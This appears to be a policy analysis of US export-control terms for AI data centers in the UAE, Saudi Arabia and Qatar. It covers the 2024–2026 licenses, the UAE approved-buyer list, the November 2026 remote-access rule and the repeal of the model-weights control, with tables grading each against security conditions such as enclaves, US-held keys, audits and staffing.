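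Estonia pioneered the data embassy, a data center governed by another country's law, to keep backups of its government data safe in Luxembourg. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*.

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a more ambitious law, the draft Global AI Hub Law, which would offer embassy status to foreign computer systems in general, including those of companies building AI data centers. The draft describes three hub models with different arrangements for operation, oversight and jurisdiction, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. The public consultation closed in May 2025, and it is unclear whether the law has advanced since.

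Under the draft, operators of foreign systems would answer only to the laws of their home countries, and the Saudi state could not intrude. An American court, but not a Saudi one, could order an American cloud company to produce records from its hub in Riyadh. This would address Brookings's concern about foreign law. It could also help auditors, because Saudi secrecy rules would no longer stop an operator from handing over its records.

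The protection would come from an agreement between the two governments. EnterpriseAM notes that the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, may not apply to data centers. A Saudi law alone would be weak protection, because the Saudi government could withdraw the status. Stephen Beard, who arranges data center deals at the property firm Knight Frank, thought the draft would reassure investors but asked Computer Weekly, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?"

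Legal immunity does not protect a data center from hackers, bribed technicians or a third country's drones, and it cannot physically stop soldiers. The United States embassy in Tehran had full diplomatic protection when Iranian students seized it in 1979. A data center also depends more on its surroundings than an embassy does, since it draws electricity from the local grid and sends data through cables that cross Saudi territory. Amrik Sangha, a consultant at the law firm Gateley, said the kingdom still had to deal with private cables that would carry foreign data without monitoring.

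Immunity could make smuggling harder to detect. Saudi officials could not enter a hub to count chips or look for barred customers, so the home country would have to make those checks.

If an agreement ended, the draft would give the guest country 120 days to retrieve its data. That suits a government that keeps backups in Riyadh. An American AI developer already has its model weights at home and would instead need proof that every copy abroad had been deleted. A hostile host would also have the most reason to copy the weights during those 120 days. If the weights were encrypted and the keys were held in the United States, the developer could at least stop releasing keys on the first day.

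### What is left to the operator

The table shows grades for the five proposals. The last row lists what an operator could still decide for itself if a government adopted each proposal as written.

| Condition | Dent and Rumley | Middle East Institute | Hussain | Chip Security Act | Saudi draft law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Required: cybersecurity standards, not yet written | Suggested: public standards, no level | Silent | Silent | Silent |
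| Enclaves | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| US-held keys | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Audit rights | Required: continuous checks, no stated right of entry | Suggested: public reporting rules | Suggested: reports on each shipment | Suggested: site audits are one option | Silent: left to agreements between governments |
| Staffing rules | Suggested, through the G42 example | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
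| Left to the operator | Keys, and protection against the host | Anything the published terms omit | All security inside the building | Weights, keys and staff | All technical security |

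## What Washington has required in its Gulf approvals

Washington has set terms for Gulf data centers since 2024, but most are in unpublished licenses and agreements. Here, a term is *official* if a government document contains it, *reported* if it comes from a company, a journalist or an unnamed official, and *unknown* if nobody has made it public.

| Date | Who may receive chips | Number of chips | Security terms |
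|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, for a site in the UAE | Reported: the equivalent of 21,500 A100s by January 2025 | Reported in part |
| November 2025 | G42 and Humain | Official: up to 35,000 GB300s each | Official in one phrase, otherwise unknown |
| July 2026 | Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Official: no limit | Official: limits on recipients and uses |
| November 2026 | Buyers in Qatar | Reported: up to 300,000 through 2028 | Unknown |

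A separate rule of November 2026 limits what data centers worldwide may rent to Chinese companies, including those in the Gulf.

### Microsoft's site in the UAE

When Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024, it said the two companies had signed a binding agreement on handling the technology safely, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. The public knows this agreement mainly through Microsoft's descriptions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters a month later that G42 would have to check who its customers were and could not let Chinese companies use the technology to train AI models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

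Arbitration lets Microsoft avoid relying on Emirati courts, but it is slow, and damages cannot undo the theft of model weights. It also makes Microsoft responsible for policing a partner it has invested in.

The export license came later that year. Axios reported in December 2024 that it required Microsoft to keep certain people out of the facility:

- people from countries under a US arms embargo, or on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List
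- anyone physically in China
- the Chinese government and anyone working for an organization with headquarters in China.

The license appears to have covered remote administrators as well as visitors, since a ban on access by people in China makes sense only if "access" includes logging in remotely.

All the reported restrictions concern China and other embargoed countries. They would not stop an Emirati technician, or a former Emirati intelligence officer, from working in the server room. The annex to the AI Diffusion Rule, published a month after the Axios report, had the same gap. But Microsoft operated the site, so an American company decided who could enter.

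In the Reuters interview, Smith described a "vault within a vault", a part of the data center where the chips and model weights would sit behind their own physical barriers. G42 staff could look after the rest of the building without entering that part. Smith said that model weights could not yet be encrypted while in use and that a promising solution was at least a year away. Encrypted links between GPUs, which large models need, arrived only with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

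Smith was describing options rather than license terms. A vault would protect readable weights from the building's other staff, but not from soldiers, and it would work with chips that lack enclaves. The reported license terms do not specify who must hold the keys to the encrypted copies.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved more chips for it that September, under updated safeguards. The new licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. The content of the updated safeguards is unknown.

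### G42's own controls

G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. The company, which the system is supposed to restrain, reports that it includes continuous monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking of the chips.

Monitoring can show whether a machine is switched on, how hard it is working and which account is using it. A location check can show that a chip is still near Abu Dhabi. Cryptographic tracking normally relies on a secret built into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a new random number whenever a server requests a signature. No other chip can produce that signature, so a thief could not pass the check by replacing a stolen GPU with a cheaper one.

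A chip that fails to reply may have broken, lost its network connection or left the country, and someone has to go and look to find out which. If 35,000 chips are due to report every day and 0.1 percent fail to, G42's staff have 35 cases to explain each day. An outside official would learn much more from a list of the unexplained cases than from a statement that the system was working.

The system's value to Washington therefore depends on what American officials can see. They might get live data, a summary twice a year, or records only when they ask. If G42 can edit the records before officials see them, the system mainly protects G42 from its own employees and customers. Records copied directly to a server in the United States would be harder for G42 to alter.

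The July 2026 rule does not require G42 to run this system or share its data. G42 has commercial reasons to do so, because BIS must decide by April 2027 whether the company keeps its status and American customers may insist on it in their contracts.

### The approvals of November 2025

The Commerce Department officially describes the terms for G42 and Humain as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Both companies therefore had to report something, but the phrase doesn't specify what, how often or to whom. "Security" could mean anything from fences to the handling of model weights.

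Some of the license terms have come out indirectly. Just Security writes that export licenses had limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, so at least some licenses must have included rules about customers. It also reports that Commerce approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. That was also a kind of condition, but it did not protect the chips.

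The approvals covered about a third of the 100,000 chips that G42 had sought each year and 6 percent of the 600,000 that Humain had spoken of acquiring over three years. Approving small batches let Washington check compliance each time before approving more. By July 2026, only a first batch, of unknown size, had reached G42.

American law generally keeps information from individual license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest. But Washington can publish terms when it puts them in a general rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did two months later for chip sales to China. Outsiders can therefore read more about the conditions on chip sales to China than about those on sales to Abu Dhabi.

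Secrecy also makes it harder to answer suspicions about why Washington approved a sale. Just Security notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, invested half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The order of events does not show that the investment influenced the decision. If the terms were published, outsiders could at least judge whether Commerce had asked less of G42 than of other buyers.

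### July 2026: a list of approved names

The July rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists mainly of close American allies. But buyers in the UAE still need a license for AI chips unless they are on a list in the same rule, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. If G42 bought 50,000 chips for a new site, neither it nor its supplier would have to ask BIS first. G42 could then transfer 100 of those chips to the defense ministry without a license, but it would need one to transfer them to ADNOC, the state oil company, because ADNOC is not on the list.

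The approval applies to a company rather than a building. In the Federal Register text, the address column for G42 and Core42 contains only "reserved". BIS therefore does not need to inspect, or even know about, a new site before chips arrive there. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's annex, G42 would have had to show that its facilities met the security standards.

The final recipient and all end users must be on the list, but the purchaser and any company that handles the chips on the way do not have to be. For example, a Dubai trading company could buy 1,000 chips and store them for a week before delivering them to G42. Selling them to someone else would be illegal, but G42's monitoring could not detect the sale until the chips failed to arrive. The annex had tried to address this with secure transport plans and an inventory check on delivery.

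Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The October 2024 data center program also gave the Defense and Energy departments a role in reviewing applications. The July rule does not require Commerce to consult the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and knows what a large cluster could do for a weapons program.

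BIS expects the whole rule to reduce license applications, including those for goods other than chips, by about 50 a year, which it says will save exporters 25 hours of paperwork and $950. Washington also gave up the chance to set conditions through those licenses for the companies and agencies on the list.

### The duties that remain

The rule leaves several legal duties in place, but they concern who receives the chips and what they do with them.

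| Duty | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All end users must be on the list | G42 cannot pass chips to an unlisted Emirati startup | Who works in the server room |
| Rules on dangerous uses and users still apply | No chips for a Chinese weapons program without a license | How the operator protects weights |
| Chinese-owned companies need a license everywhere | No chips for the Dubai office of a Chinese company | Use of the building by the Emirati state |
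| G42 and Core42 lose their status in April 2027 unless BIS acts | BIS can ask for new promises before then | What BIS will ask for |

Part 744 of the export regulations sets the limits on uses and users, and Covington confirms that being on the list does not override them. The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China also still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reaffirmed that requirement in May.

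None of these duties covers locks, guards, cybersecurity, staff vetting, encryption or outside audits. G42 could keep a copy of an American model and its decryption key in the same unguarded room without breaking the July rule. G42's contract with the model's developer might forbid this, but the US government would not be a party to it.

The rule makes it easier for American companies to buy equipment for guarding a site, because they can import thermal cameras and other controlled goods under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at Skadden, points out that G42 and Core42 may receive chips without a license but cannot use that exception. The exception carries conditions and record-keeping duties, but its conditions do not apply to AI chips for listed buyers, because those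 chips need neither a license nor an exception.

The rule is unclear about how G42 and Core42 could keep their status past the April 2027 deadline. Its introduction suggests that they would keep it by becoming American companies, but doesn't define what that means. Under the text of the list, their authorization expires automatically on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On that wording, they would need a notice from BIS to stay authorized even if American investors had bought most of G42, and BIS could use the occasion to require audits, enclaves or American-held keys.

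The rule also leaves unclear which conditions apply to chips that G42 received earlier. The November 2025 conditions may still apply to those chips but not to identical ones bought after July. If so, G42 would have two sets of machines under different terms, perhaps in the same data hall.

### Commerce's reasons and the critics

Commerce mainly presented the July rule as a reward for an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also says the UAE is committed to preventing diversion and has reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States.

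The rule itself gives more detail on diversion. BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in export controls and has an export control officer there who works with the Emirati authorities. An officer based there can follow up on a suspicious shipment much faster than someone in Washington, but the rule does not say the officer may enter G42's data centers.

These reasons help in judging whether chips will disappear, but much less in judging whether the weights would be safe from the Emirati government. A reliable military partner can still want to copy a valuable model, and its customs officers can be good at catching smugglers without affecting what its intelligence services do.

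Just Security, writing later in July, argued that Washington had given up its oversight for very little. It made three criticisms about security:

- Limits on remote use by Chinese companies had been conditions of the licenses, so they disappeared along with the licensing requirement.
- Model weights would be harder to protect because the US government had less visibility and legal authority.
- The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia.

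*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says press reports overstated the change, since BIS must approve recipients by name and the underlying controls remain. That is a fair correction to claims that anyone in the UAE can now buy American chips, but it does not answer Just Security's concern about G42, which already has approval by name.

The criticism about Chinese customers was well founded in July. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not in itself an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company renting G42's machines over the internet probably did not count as an "end user" who had to be on the list. The November rule has since closed much of this gap. The same rule strengthened the criticism about weights by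 removing the only export control written specifically for them.

Just Security also expected other countries, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, to ask for the same exemption. If Washington agreed, the conditions on Humain's chips could disappear, as G42's did. Saudi Arabia had not received one by early December 2026.

### Qatar

The November 2026 agreement with Qatar reportedly allows up to 300,000 chips through 2028 and reserves two thirds of them for sites run by American companies. The reported Emirati deal would give American companies four fifths of the chips.

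If the other operators' 100,000 chips were all GB200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, which is below Carnegie's threshold of 400,000 for Gulf companies over two years. Newer chips would raise the total, and it would reach the threshold if each chip equaled four H100s.

The phrase "run by American companies" is also vague. An American company might own the chips and control the building, or it might only manage machines that belong to a Qatari state fund. In the second case, the fund could replace the American company when the contract ended, and the new manager would take over the hardware.

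The security terms for Qatar are unknown. But Qatar is in Country Group D:4, like Saudi Arabia, so its buyers normally need licenses for advanced chips. Unless Washington grants an exemption like the Emirati one, BIS can set conditions for each shipment and refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks them. In this respect, Washington has more control over a Qatari operator than it currently has over G42.

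### November 2026: a limit on Chinese customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on November 15, and the rule took effect four days later. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule sets a published, numerical limit on what a Gulf data center can do for Chinese customers.

BIS controls the chips used to rent out computing power, but the rental itself is still not an export. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance BIS used for its 2025 caps. About 760 H100s or 300 GB200s provide 12 million TPP.

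The requirement applies to all operators, including those on the July list, because it is in Part 744. Suppose G42 has a data center full of GB200s and a Chinese company wants to rent some of them:

| What G42 rents out | Approximate TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 250 chips at one site | 9.9 million | No |
| 400 chips at one site | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 250 chips at each of two linked sites | 19.8 million | Yes |
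| 250 chips at each of two separate sites | 9.9 million per site | No |

Sites are linked if they share resources and balance work as a single system. This matters if the UAE spreads the Abu Dhabi campus over several locations, because an operator that connected them to serve large customers would also have to add up its Chinese business across all of them.

The limit is low enough to prevent a company from training the most advanced models at a single site. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 control on weights. A Chinese company could rent the same amount from each of several unconnected operators, but splitting one training run among them would be slow and difficult. It could more easily use the machines for smaller models or to answer users' queries.

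The control also covers a data center that starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Changing how the chips are used can count as a transfer that needs a license, even if the company that has them was not involved in the original sale. Mixing American chips with foreign equipment does not avoid the requirement.

Data centers that were already above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The deadline falls seven weeks before G42's approval expires, so BIS will know whether the company has complied before deciding on its status.

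Under the ownership checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an operator in Abu Dhabi could not rely on a customer's Singapore address. It would have to find out which person or company owned the Singapore company, and then who owned that owner.

The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent 5,000 GPUs without a license to improve its recommendations. The same GPUs can train a language model. To tell which the customer is doing, the operator would need to look at the software or at patterns in the machines' activity. An enclave would hide the software, and an attestation report would help only if the operator knew what the approved program was.

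The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that could include import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A lower status could undo some of what the UAE gained in July. This gives the Emirati government a reason to supervise G42's customers itself, although the threat depends on Washington being willing to punish a close military partner.

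Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important issues. The law firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so an operator that rented chips to Chinese companies before November may dispute any penalty.

### The end of the control on weights

The November rule formally removed the export control on closed model weights that BIS introduced in January 2025. According to Gayed, BIS also deleted the definition of "model weights" from the export regulations.

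BIS never enforced the control, so the repeal changed little in practice. But officials could have started enforcing it before the repeal, whereas now they would have to write new rules, which could take months. No export rule now specifically covers an American developer copying its best model to a G42 data center.

Washington can still protect model weights through chip licenses. A license for Humain could, for example, bar its machines from running closed American models outside enclaves whose keys are held in the United States. There is no such license for G42, the Emirati government or the eight American companies while they are on the list, so protection at their sites depends on what the model's developer and the site's operator agree.

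Gayed reports that BIS also removed the program for approving data centers in advance (VEU) from the regulations. If the removal covers the original October 2024 version, an operator in Riyadh or Doha can no longer get a single lasting approval by meeting security standards. It would have to get licenses one at a time or wait for its government to negotiate an exemption.

Washington also treats American companies differently depending on where they build. An American company building in Malaysia, one of the five countries that the November rule singled out for smuggling risks, can receive chips without a license only if the supplier reports the shipments. The first monthly reports were due on December 1. The July rule has no equivalent reporting requirement for the same company's site in Abu Dhabi.

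### Grades

The table grades the public terms on the five conditions. "Unknown" means the terms are secret, so they could be stricter than any of the think tanks' proposals or omit the condition.

| Condition | Microsoft, 2024 | G42 and Humain, November 2025 | UAE list, July 2026 | Qatar, November 2026 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Unknown: a separate vault reported as an option | Unknown: "rigorous" security, no published standard | Silent | Unknown | Silent: repeals the control on weights |
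| Enclaves | Unknown | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Silent |
| US-held keys | Unknown | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Silent |
| Audit rights | Unknown | Required (official): reporting, with any right of entry unknown | Silent: a BIS officer in the country, but no stated right of entry | Unknown | Silent: checks on customers, not on the site |
| Staffing rules | Required (reported): no access for people with specified ties to China or other embargoed countries | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Silent |
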